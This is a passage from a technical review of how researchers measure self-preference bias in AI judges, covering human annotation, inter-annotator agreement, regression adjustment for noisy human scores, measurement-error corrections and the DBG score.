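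Some annotators may now paste the task into a chatbot, whose labels would tend to share an AI judge's preferences and hide its bias. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) disabled copying and pasting and ran several bot checks to reduce this. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who were shown a model's suggested labels moved towards them. When those labels were used to grade the model, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. Similarly, an AI judge would look less biased than it is if it were compared with annotators who had seen its suggestions.

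An expert gold subset is a small set of items labelled by experts, against which researchers can check cheaper verdicts. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) had three experts from each online community assess 50 examples from that community, 200 in all, and took the majority verdict as the reference. The combined verdict of several AI models matched this reference about 78% of the time. Researchers can also use a gold subset to measure how often ordinary annotators err in each direction. They can then correct the annotators' win rate with the formula that Gao and colleagues use for an AI judge's win rate.

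Finally, the researcher has to combine the verdicts, and a majority vote tends to exaggerate a lead. If each of three annotators independently has a 63% chance of preferring the first answer in every pair, the first answer wins 63% of the votes but 69% of the majorities. If the three always agree, both figures are 63%. Discarding split verdicts also changes the result. In *Who Judges Matters*, the two remaining annotators agreed on 266 of the 400 pairs, and the AI panel matched their verdict on 57.1% of those. Counting the other 134 pairs as ties instead of leaving them out lowered the panel's match rate to 38.0%.

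### A human check on GPT-4's self-preference

Panickssery and colleagues added a human evaluation to the NeurIPS version of their paper. They took 50 news articles from each of their two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, and paired the summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 for each article, which gave 300 pairs. Three people judged each pair, giving 900 verdicts.

The 20 annotators, hired through the freelance site Upwork, were English speakers in the United States with bachelor's degrees in the humanities. Each earned $60 for 45 comparisons. The intended rate was about $20 an hour, which allows about four minutes to read an article and compare two summaries. Annotators had to enter 1 or 2 and could not declare a tie. Their instructions, unlike the AI judges' prompt, included the tip that a longer summary is not necessarily better.

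GPT-4's summaries won 57% of the human votes against GPT-3.5's and 63% against Llama 2's, and GPT-3.5's won 58% against Llama 2's. Each figure comes from 300 votes on only 100 pairs, so it is less precise than if each vote had been on a different pair. Panickssery and colleagues noted that people saw much smaller differences between the models than the models' self-preference implied, especially GPT-4's, and inferred that the self-preference was out of proportion to the real differences in quality.

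The table below shows each judge's average self-preference score and the average share of human votes its summaries won against those of the other two models.

| Judge | XSUM score | CNN/DailyMail score | Average score | Share of human votes | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.912 | 0.81 | 60% | 21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.582 | 0.431 | 0.51 | 51% | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.51 | 40% | 11 |

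Only GPT-4 fits the inference well. GPT-3.5 shows no excess, and Llama 2's 11-point excess probably reflects its tendency to choose by position, which pulls any score towards 0.5. GPT-4's 21-point excess may be too large. The judges also compared their own summaries with human-written ones, which the annotators did not assess, and showed their strongest self-preference in those comparisons. If the average scores include them, they overstate how much GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to other models'.

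Another problem is that the judges' scores are averages of probabilities, while the human figures are shares of votes. Two judges can therefore make the same choices and get different scores. If both prefer their own summary in 60% of pairs, but one always gives whichever summary it prefers a probability of 0.95 and the other always gives it 0.6, the first scores 0.59 and the second 0.52.

Using probabilities instead of counting choices makes little difference here. GPT-4 chose its own summary in both orders in 59.3% of XSUM pairs and 87.7% of CNN/DailyMail pairs, and its choice changed with the order in 22.8% and 8.8%. Counting each change as half a win gives 70.7% and 92.1%, close to its probability-based scores of 0.705 and 0.912.

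Annotator errors are a more serious problem. Suppose GPT-4's summary really is better in 81% of pairs and GPT-4 always picks the better one. If each annotator picks the better one only 66% of the time, GPT-4's summaries will win 60% of the votes (0.81 × 0.66 + 0.19 × 0.34). This reproduces both of GPT-4's figures in the table without any favouritism.

Two such annotators would agree on only 55% of pairs, so a measure of agreement would help to test this explanation, but the description of the human evaluation doesn't include one. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 66% and 63% for two well-known sets of human verdicts on chatbot answers. If the summary annotators also agreed 66% of the time, and all pairs were equally hard, each would have picked the better summary about 78% of the time. GPT-4's summaries, which received 60% of the votes, would then have been better in about 68% of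 pairs, leaving an excess of 13 points.

Some favouritism by GPT-4 is therefore plausible, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much. They also do not show how GPT-4 and the annotators judged the same pairs, so readers cannot calculate GPT-4's harmful rate or equal-opportunity gap.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which people who independently assess the same items give the same verdicts. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of items on which two annotators match. It can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other, because even annotators who pay no attention will then often match by chance.

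Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(expected disagreement).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even when some ratings are missing, and on graded scales it can give large disagreements more weight than small ones. Cohen's kappa, another common measure, corrects for chance in a similar way but compares only two annotators at a time.

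Suppose two annotators each label 100 answers as "sound" or "flawed". The table shows two sets of results with the same raw agreement.

| | Mostly sound answers | Evenly divided answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "sound" | 90 | 46 |
| Both say "flawed" | 2 | 46 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Expected disagreement | 11.3% | 50.3% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |

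The expected disagreement is the chance that two ratings drawn at random from all 200 will differ. In the first set, 188 ratings are "sound" and 12 are "flawed", which gives 2 × 188 × 12/(200 × 199), or 11.3%. The observed disagreement is 8%, so alpha is 1 − 8/11.3, or 0.29.

The low value points to a real weakness: at least one annotator called an answer flawed in 10 cases, and both did in only 2 of them. Verdicts on a strong AI judge's own answers are similarly lopsided, because annotators usually find the judge's answer better and rarely prefer the other one. The harmful rate depends entirely on those rare verdicts, so two annotators could agree on 92% of pairs and still be a poor basis for measuring it.

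How high alpha or kappa should be depends on the task. *Who Judges Matters* required a kappa of at least 0.40, and its two remaining annotators reached 0.48. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, prefer to use experts' agreement on the same question as the benchmark for everyone. Alpha among their three experts ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 across 21 questions. The experts agreed more about visible features, such as whether a reply gave advice, than about whether it showed understanding.

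High agreement does not prove that annotators are right. If all of them overlook the same false claim, they agree perfectly.

### Experts and crowd workers

Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, are cheaper than experts and easier to find. Kumar and colleagues had experts, crowd workers and several AI models rate 200 text conversations in which one person offered another emotional support. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that gives large differences more weight. The median was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but its table supports 0.33.) Neither averaging several crowd ratings nor an hour of training closed the gap.

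*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found a similar pattern in coding texts, where AI models agreed with the original human coders about as well as those coders agreed with one another, while crowd workers agreed with the original coders less. But according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 20 language tasks and found that the models' verdicts were closer to those of non-experts than experts.

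The two patterns distort a bias study in opposite directions. If crowd workers make more random errors, the win rates calculated from their verdicts move towards 50%, and a judge whose own answers are better looks more biased towards them than it is. If crowd workers share the judge's tastes, they prefer the same answers and the bias looks too small. A researcher who has only crowd verdicts cannot easily tell which has happened.

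Experts are not automatically the right reference either. In Kumar and colleagues' study, crowd workers gave higher ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions, which suggests leniency. Yet on six of nine questions about how supported a person would feel, the crowd's ratings were closer than the experts' to those of the people who had sought support. Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness inflated the ratings of both the crowd workers and the support seekers. Even so, if a study is about how replies feel to those who receive them, there is a strong case for using the recipients' own ratings as the reference.

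### Objections to human judgment as ground truth

People share some of the tastes of AI judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 human choices from the training data of reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. When only one of two answers was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. If the model used as a judge writes many lists, and both the judge and the annotators like them, the lists count as quality in the human reference and the study finds no bias. Sometimes that is correct, because a list can make an answer easier to use. A confident tone is harder to defend as quality. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) cites Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that an assertive tone affects how truthful people think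 an answer is.

Human and AI preferences overlap only partly, however. Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and collected three human verdicts on each of 100 pairs per feature. People chose the more flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85% of cases. Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers with citations and found that greater length slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning human votes, though the effect could be zero. Two of their four AI judges strongly preferred longer answers. Human verdicts can therefore expose much of a judge's preference for length or flattery, even if they don't expose its preference for lists.

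A more damaging objection is that people miss errors, especially in long or specialised answers. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write pairs of long factual answers, then planted errors in one answer of each pair. On average, three non-expert annotators called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the answer without planted errors in 77% of the rest. They were therefore right on about 63% of all pairs and wrong on 19%. A simple GPT-4o judge was also right on 63%, and on 81% with a fact-checking tool. If the judge had written the accurate answers itself, using the annotators' verdicts as the reference would count many of its correct verdicts with the tool as bias.

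Published labels also contain errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that human annotators had labelled as consistent with their source articles and found inconsistencies in 128.

One remedy is to give annotators better tools. For the re-examined summaries, a model listed as many possible errors as it could find, and people decided which were real. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several annotation methods against human-verified labels. On questions with fairly clear answers, unaided annotators matched those labels 81% of the time, while a process that combined AI models with human guidance matched them 87% of the time. On more subjective questions, the figures were 76% and 77%. However, annotators may defer to the tool on matters of opinion as well as fact. A bias study can limit this by using a search engine, or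 a model unrelated to the judge, and by asking the tool for possible errors instead of a preferred answer.

Annotators may also disagree because they have different tastes. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained readers chose the prompted AI models' passages for writing quality about 27% of the time, and general readers chose them about 57% of the time (both figures are derived from the reported odds ratios). If an AI judge had written those passages and chose them 57% of the time, it would have no surplus measured against the general readers, but a surplus of about 30 percentage points measured against the trained readers.

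The general readers' preference for AI prose was too consistent across thousands of verdicts to be chance, even though they agreed with one another less than the trained readers did (a kappa of 0.08 against 0.41). Chakrabarty and colleagues treat this preference as a distinct taste, so the trained readers' higher agreement is not enough reason to rely on them alone. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) likewise found groups of readers who valued different features of a story. One group, mostly lay readers, cared about accessible and varied language. Averaging groups that differ this much produces a reference that may represent nobody. It is better to choose the readers the answers are meant for, or to report the bias separately for each group. The choice may matter less for other text. After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model on individual authors' complete works, both the trained and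 the general readers preferred its prose to the human passages.

Feng and colleagues make the broadest case against human gold standards. They argue that annotators disagree too often, overlook subtle errors in long answers and favour answers that match their own false beliefs. They propose testing AI judges for consistency instead. Each judge compares six answers to a question in pairs, in both orders. They then measure how often the verdict changes with the order, and how many verdicts would have to change to form a coherent ranking. No ranking is possible, for example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

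Feng and colleagues gave 20 graduate students a sample of 50 questions, each with six answers. The students' verdicts changed with the order of the answers in 14.5% of pairs when the six answers came from models of very different ability, and in 33.2% when all six came from one model. On answers from one model, the rates for 13 AI judges ranged from 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent, to 57.3% for the least consistent.

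The comparison is unfair to the students, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people so that nobody could rely on memory. A changed verdict may therefore mean only that two students disagreed, whereas each AI judge was compared with itself. The 33.2% is good evidence that a single human verdict on two similar answers is unreliable, but it does not show that individual people contradict themselves that often.

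Consistency also cannot replace a measure of quality in a study of favouritism, because a judge that always ranked its own answer first and ranked the others coherently would get a perfect score on both of Feng and colleagues' measures. Feng and colleagues checked whether those measures also track accuracy by comparing them with results on LLMBar, a benchmark whose correct answers come from human annotators.

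## Adjusting for human scores by regression, and the error that noise leaves behind

When an AI judge grades answers one at a time, a researcher can use human grades to predict what grade the judge should give each answer. If the judge grades its own answers above the prediction but not other models' answers, the excess is an estimate of self-preference bias. Evangelia Spiliopoulou, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues at Amazon Web Services used a regression to do this in *Play Favorites*. A regression fits an equation to data, with a separate term for each influence on the outcome, in this case including favouritism and quality. When the human grades are noisy, the regression doesn't fully separate the two, and the remaining error tends to make strong models look biased towards themselves.

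### The terms of the model

Spiliopoulou and colleagues write each score that a judge gives as a sum:

judge's score = baseline + leniency + slope × human score + own-answer term + family term + dimension effect + error.

Each judge has its own leniency, a constant that it adds to every answer's score, and its own slope, which is how much its score rises when the human score rises by one point. The own-answer term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and its size is the estimate of self-preference bias. The family term applies when a different model from the judge's family wrote the answer. Because the regression pools scores for several dimensions of quality, such as conciseness and helpfulness, each dimension has a constant too. The error is the part of the judge's score that the other terms don't explain.

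For illustration, Spiliopoulou and colleagues simulate a judge with a slope of 0.8 and an own-answer term of 0.25. When two answers both have a human score of 0.5, this judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

Without a leniency term, a judge that scores every answer too high would appear to favour its own. Suppose a judge gives every answer 0.10 more than humans do. A researcher who looked only at the judge's scores for its own answers would find a bias of 0.10, even though the judge raises every other model's scores by the same amount.

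The slope matters because judges stretch or compress the scale. Suppose humans give a judge's own answers 0.90 on average and other models' answers 0.70, and the judge is fair but has a slope of 0.5. Its average scores for the two groups will differ by only 0.10. If the researcher subtracts the human gap of 0.20 from the judge's gap, the judge appears biased against itself by 0.10. If its answers had been the weaker ones, the same judge would have appeared biased in its own favour. A regression that includes the slope predicts the gap of 0.10, so the researcher finds no bias.

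The regression also assumes that, apart from favouritism, the judge and the human raters have the same preferences. Spiliopoulou and colleagues give the example of a judge that writes short answers but scores long ones higher, a preference the human raters don't share. The lower scores it gives to short answers could cancel out its favouritism, leaving the own-answer term near zero.

### Nine judges and 5,364 answers

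Spiliopoulou and colleagues chose 596 prompts from existing datasets, including Chatbot Arena and the two news collections that Panickssery and colleagues used. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered every prompt in November 2024, for a total of 5,364 answers. The same models then scored the answers on six dimensions: completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. Three trained raters scored each answer with the same rubric, and the mean of their scores was the quality reference. Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.28 across the dimensions, although all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time.

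GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores predicted. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower, and Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Most judges showed more self-preference bias on open-ended questions than on summaries.

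The biases are around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Because the average scores mostly lie between 0.90 and 1.0, a bonus of 0.02 could decide whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks higher.

The published intervals are 90% intervals, which are 16% narrower than 95% intervals. Each has a 10% chance of showing a bias in a judge that has none, so a study of nine unbiased judges would wrongly report a bias in about one on average.

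The intervals may also have the wrong width. The appendix to *Play Favorites* uses White standard errors, which allow some scores to be noisier than others but treat all scores as independent. It describes no adjustment for shared prompts or shared human scores. Yet up to 290,000 judge scores come from 596 prompts, and each human score appears nine times in the data, once for each judge.

Shared answers and shared prompts can have opposite effects on the standard error. A judge that misreads an answer may mark it down on several dimensions at once. If the errors in its six scores for an answer had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of their average would be about 1.6 times what it would be if the errors were independent. But every model answered every prompt, so when the judge is unusually harsh on a prompt, it gives lower scores to its own and other models' answers alike, and much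 of that effect cancels in the comparison. *Who Judges Matters* accounts for both effects by clustering by prompt.

### How noise becomes apparent bias

Noise in the human scores shifts the estimate itself, so even perfect standard errors would not reveal its effect. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variability among raters can inflate their estimates. They do not calculate by how much, but the size of the error can be calculated from their model.

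Suppose one judge scores answers on one dimension. Let *Q* be the true quality of an answer, and suppose the judge's score depends on *Q* with slope *β*, plus a bonus *γ* if the judge wrote the answer. The human score equals *Q* plus random noise that averages zero whoever wrote the answer. Reliability, *λ*, is the share of the variation in human scores that reflects real differences in quality among answers with the same kind of author (the judge itself or an unrelated model). Let *Δ* be the mean quality of the judge's own answers minus that of unrelated models' answers.

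Noise in the human scores flattens the fitted slope, which tends to *βλ* instead of *β*. Some answers get high human scores only by chance. The judge's scores don't reflect that chance error, so they rise less steeply with the human score than with true quality.

Noise does not have this effect on the averages for whole groups of answers, because over hundreds of answers it cancels out. The human averages therefore differ by about *Δ*, and the judge's averages differ by *γ* + *βΔ*. To find the own-answer term, the regression subtracts the part of the judge's gap that the human scores explain, which is the fitted slope times *Δ*:

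estimated bias = *γ* + *βΔ* − *βλΔ* = *γ* + *β*(1 − *λ*)*Δ*.

The last term is spurious. It vanishes if the human scores are perfectly reliable or if the judge's answers are exactly as good as those of unrelated models. Otherwise it is positive when the judge's answers are better and negative when they are worse. The usual pattern, in which strong models seem to favour themselves and weak models seem self-critical, could therefore appear without any favouritism.

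The same effect produced the fair judge's large equal-opportunity gap in the earlier calculation. When a strong and a weak model's answers have the same human score, the strong model's answer is probably slightly better, so a fair judge will tend to score it higher.

To put a number on the spurious term, a researcher first needs the reliability of the human scores. Alpha for numerical ratings is roughly the reliability of a single rater, and the Spearman-Brown formula converts this into the reliability of the mean of *k* raters:

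*λ* = *k* × *α*/(1 + (*k* − 1) × *α*).

With an alpha of 0.28 and three raters, the reliability of the average human score is 0.84/1.56, or 0.54. If the judge's slope is 0.8 and its own answers are better by 0.05, the spurious bias is 0.8 × (1 − 0.54) × 0.05, or about 0.018. This is almost as large as the biases that Spiliopoulou and colleagues report. But the slope and the quality difference are assumed, and a quality difference of 0.02 would give a spurious bias of only 0.007.

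The reliability could also be lower than 0.54. A separate team of more expert annotators rescored 210 of the answers. If both teams' averages are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the correlation between the averages is an estimate of reliability. It was 0.33 on average, and ranged from 0.12 for conciseness to 0.56 for helpfulness, although the teams agreed in a weaker sense, with 91% of the original annotations falling within the range of the three expert scores. A reliability of 0.33 would raise the spurious bias in the example to 0.027. Alpha also counts differences between strong and weak models as real variation, while the formula needs reliability among answers with the same kind of author. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) explains that reliability within such a group can only be equal or lower.

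This problem has come up many times in other fields. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. The link between sales and deaths disappeared when they controlled for the recorded temperature, but a correlation of 0.33 remained when they controlled instead for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40. They found a spurious link in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

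A larger sample makes such false findings more likely, because the interval shrinks around the wrong value. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that, with 3,000 observations and modest correlations, the false-positive rate is 16% at a reliability of 0.8 and 48% at 0.4, instead of the intended 5%. Their finding that moderate reliability was worse than very low reliability is an artefact, as *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* shows using derivations that allow the two variables to differ in reliability. In a study of AI judges, the researcher knows who wrote each answer and only the quality measure is noisy, so more noise always means a larger spurious bias.

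### Which robustness checks bear on the noise

Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated their analysis in several ways and reached broadly the same conclusions each time. The estimates barely changed when they added a term for the length of each answer, or when they replaced the straight line between human and judge scores with a flexible curve. They also fitted ordered logistic regressions, which treat scores as ranked categories instead of numbers, separately for each dimension. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves. But these three checks use the same noisy human scores, so a spurious bias caused by that noise would survive in all of them.

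Replacing the human scores is a better test. For each model family in turn, Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed that family's answers and judgments from the data, then used the average score from its judges as the reference for everyone else. The results were similar, so the human raters' particular mistakes cannot fully explain them. However, an AI reference is also imperfect, and random error in any reference raises the bias estimates for strong models and lowers them for weak ones. Two noisy references can therefore produce similar results even if no judge favours itself. The check would be more convincing with evidence that the AI reference was much more reliable than the human one.

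Removing the weakest models tests the noise explanation more directly, because it changes *Δ*. Suppose GPT-4o's answers have a mean quality of 0.98, and the seven models outside its family consist of five at 0.95 and two at 0.88, so *Δ* is 0.05. Without the two weakest models, *Δ* is 0.03 and the spurious bias falls from 0.018 to 0.011, while any real favouritism stays the same. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed the weakest models, the estimates decreased slightly, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained statistically significant. They suggest that a narrower range of quality leaves less room for differences in scoring. Noise would also produce a decrease, but a slight one suggests that noise is not the only cause of the estimated bias. The test is imperfect because a narrower range of quality can also make the human scores less reliable, which would partly offset the fall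 in spurious bias.

Some of the individual results are hard to explain by noise. Llama 3 8B's bias against itself was strongest on faithfulness, where the human raters saw minimal differences between models. Averages over hundreds of answers are fairly precise even when single scores are not, so *Δ* must have been small on this dimension, and so must the spurious bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older models in the study, had a positive estimate, although noise would have lowered it unless the model's answers were better than those of the unrelated models. The positive estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are harder to interpret, because both are strong models and noise produces positive estimates for strong models.

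### Correcting the estimate

The most direct remedy is to hire more raters. The table continues the example, with a slope of 0.8, a quality difference of 0.05 and a single-rater reliability of 0.28.

| Raters per answer | Reliability of their mean | Spurious bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.005 |

The gains from adding raters shrink quickly, and even 20 raters leave some error. A study that already has three raters per answer can check for this error by running the regression with one rater's scores, then with the mean of two, then with the mean of all three. Real favouritism would not change with the number of raters, but if noise contributes to the estimated bias, the estimate should fall as raters are added. In the table's example, it falls by 0.010 between one rater and three.

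Another remedy uses one rater's scores as an instrument for another's. An instrument is a variable that helps isolate the reliable part of a noisy measurement. The researcher first predicts rater A's scores from rater B's scores and the authorship of each answer, then uses these predictions in place of A's scores in the main regression. If A and B make independent errors, B's scores cannot predict A's errors, so the predictions contain only the part of A's scores that reflects quality.

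In the example, an ordinary regression on a single rater's scores would give a slope of 0.8 × 0.28, or 0.22. Using rater B as the instrument restores the slope to 0.8, because the estimate is the covariance between the judge and rater B divided by the covariance between the two raters, and noise affects neither covariance. The correct slope removes the spurious bias. With three raters, the researcher can use each in turn as the instrument for the mean of the other two and average the results.

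Jerzak and Jessee warn that instruments overcorrect the slope when researchers have rescaled their noisy scores to a standard deviation of 1, as is common for measures of political ideology. This problem does not affect the own-answer term, provided the researcher rescales the scores for all the answers together, because changing the units of the human score changes its slope but none of the other terms.

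A researcher who knows the reliability can use an errors-in-variables model, which builds the measurement error into the analysis. One version, regression calibration, replaces each human score with the best guess of the true quality. *Propensity score adjustment when errors in achievement measures inform treatment assignment* (2025) describes how to make this guess from the noisy score and the other variables in the model, which here include authorship. Suppose an AI model's answers average 0.97 and one answer has a human score of 0.80. With a reliability of 0.54, the best guess is 0.97 − 0.54 × 0.17, or 0.88. The researcher must pull each score towards the average for its own group of authors, because pulling every score towards the overall average would only rescale the scores and leave the spurious bias intact.

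The same correction can be made by hand, because the spurious bias equals the fitted slope times (1 − *λ*)/*λ* times the difference between the human averages. In the example the fitted slope is 0.43, so the spurious bias is 0.43 × 0.46/0.54 × 0.05 = 0.018, as before. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating such corrections over a range of reliabilities when the true one is uncertain. If the regression had estimated a bias of 0.02 with these values, the corrected bias would be positive only if the reliability were above 0.52. This threshold is barely below the 0.54 implied by alpha and well above the 0.33 implied by the expert scores.

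Simulation-extrapolation adds artificial noise to the human scores to estimate what the regression would give if they had no noise. The researcher adds noise at several levels, typically with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the variance of the existing noise, and reruns the regression many times at each level. The researcher then fits a curve to the estimates and extends it back to zero total noise. In the example, where there is no true bias, the estimate would rise from 0.018 with no added noise to 0.029 at the highest level. Extending a quadratic curve back to zero total noise gives 0.0085, so the method removes only about half of the spurious bias.

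This undercorrection seems to be typical. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) compared the two methods on simulated medical data, estimating the effect of the noisy variable itself, which corresponds to the slope on the human score. Regression calibration had a median error of 0.8%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Simulation-extrapolation underestimated the effect by a median of 19%, and its intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time. But correction makes estimates less precise. In a real dataset on blood pressure and kidney function, regression calibration raised the estimated effect from 1.18 to 2.04 and nearly doubled the width of its interval.

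Treating human raters as additional graders avoids using their scores as a predictor. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) models every score, human or AI, as the combined result of the grader, the model that wrote the answer and a term for each pairing of grader and author. Favouritism appears as an unusually high term for a judge paired with its own model. Noise in the human scores makes these terms less certain, but it does not flatten a slope as it would if the scores were a predictor. However, the model has no separate slope for each judge, so it assumes that all graders respond equally strongly to quality.

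Simple subtraction makes the same assumption, which can distort the result. If the researcher measures how much higher the judge scores its own answers than other answers, then subtracts the same gap in human scores, the result tends to *γ* − (1 − *β*)*Δ*. For a strong model with a slope between 0 and 1, this is too low, while the regression estimate is too high. If the true bias in the example were 0.010, subtraction would give 0.000 and regression would give 0.028. Statisticians call this disagreement Lord's paradox, and *Lord’s Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* describes it for studies of learning. A bias study can report both results as rough limits without knowing the reliability, unless the slope is above 1, in which case both are too high.

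The most complete approach estimates the quality of each answer together with the model's other parameters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does something close to this with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing. The chance of a higher rating depends on the summary's unknown quality, minus the rater's severity, the difficulty of the dimension and a threshold for each step of the scale. The paper fits the model separately to human and AI raters, but a bias study could fit one model to both and add a term for a judge's ratings of its own answers. Jerzak and Jessee consider joint estimation the best option where it is feasible. They warn against a popular shortcut, which is to estimate a range of plausible qualities for each item and then run the regression on random draws from those ranges. The draws add more noise and can leave the regression estimate more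 biased than it would be with no correction.

Averaging over judges also reduces the spurious bias, if every model that writes answers also serves as a judge. One model's advantage in quality is then another's disadvantage, so the spurious biases nearly cancel if the judges have similar slopes. This helps explain why adding human verdicts barely changed the estimate in *Who Judges Matters*, where every judge compared answers from all four model families. On the pairs with a human consensus, a regression gave a coefficient for same-family preference of 0.370 (in log-odds) without the human verdicts and 0.382 with them. The verdicts were noisy, but the balanced design left little difference in average quality for them to correct. Averaging does not reveal which judges are biased, though.

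Apart from such balanced designs, these corrections all require the raters' errors to average out for each author. *Double Machine Learning with Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls* (2024) states that, to use repeated measurements, each error must average zero whatever the true value, and the errors must be uncorrelated with one another. Raters who share a taste break both conditions. Suppose all the raters overrate GPT-4o's answers by 0.02 because they like the formatting, and GPT-4o as a judge does not share that taste. With the fitted slope of 0.43, the regression overstates the quality of GPT-4o's answers and lowers the estimate of its bias by about 0.009. Hiring many more raters with the same taste would bring the slope close to 0.8 and increase this error to 0.016.

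## Other models' verdicts as the measure of quality

Many studies use other AI models as the quality reference to save the cost of human annotation. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that three human annotators per answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. At that price, researchers can also afford much larger designs, including ones in which every model judges every other model's answers. But the reference models have preferences too, and the bias measured in a judge depends on whether it shares them.

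### The DBG score

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. It is the win-rate surplus, with the verdicts of a three-model panel as the measure of quality.

They derive the score from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. Let *δ* be the true quality of the judge's answer minus that of its rival's, and let *b* be a bonus that the judge adds to its own answer. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(*δ* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), and an unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(*δ*). Averaged over all questions, the difference is

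DBG = mean of [σ(*δ* + *b*) − σ(*δ*)].

For a small bonus that is only weakly related to the quality differences, this is roughly *b* times the average slope of σ. The slope is steepest when the two answers are equally good. A bonus of 0.4 raises a judge's rate of picking itself from 50% to 60% if its answers are as good as its rival's on every question, but only from 90% to 93% if they deserve to win 90% of the time. Two judges with the same bonus can therefore have very different DBG scores.

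In practice, Chen and colleagues count which answer receives the higher probability, averaged over both orders. If a judge gave its own answer a probability of 0.6 in every pair, its rate would be 60% by the formula but 100% by the count. They argue that the two rates are close when most probabilities are near 0 or 1.

The panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues chose the judges under test from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to avoid overlap with the panel, although Google makes both Gemma and Gemini. They sampled 500 items each from AlpacaEval (general instructions), WMT19 (German-to-English translation) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

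On AlpacaEval, with Llama 3.1 70B as the rival, Qwen2.5 0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5 14B scored 2.1. (The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.) When the untuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B judged each other's answers, the 8B model scored 21.6 and the 70B model 0.4. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, perhaps because they are better at judging.

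Poor judging could explain the high scores without any favouritism. If the panel preferred the 0.5B model's answers in 8% of pairs, a judge that flipped a coin would have a DBG score of 42. The fall from 41.7 to 2.1 may therefore show that larger models judge more accurately, not that they favour themselves less.

When two models judge the same pairs, their total bias depends only on their own verdicts, and the panel's verdicts determine only how that total is split between them. The tuned Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answers over Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of pairs, and Llama picked its own in 50.0%. These rates add up to 102.3%, so the total bias is 2.3 points. The panel preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5% of pairs, which gives Qwen a bias of −2.2 points and Llama a bias of 4.5.

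That division depends on which models are on the panel. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite answers and so left it off the panel. Even before any rewriting, the score for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.4 to 3.3 and the score for the 8B model fell from 21.6 to 18.7, while their total stayed at 22.0. Removing one panel member moved each score by 2.9 points, more than the bias reported for some of the larger models.

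### What 100 human verdicts say about the panel

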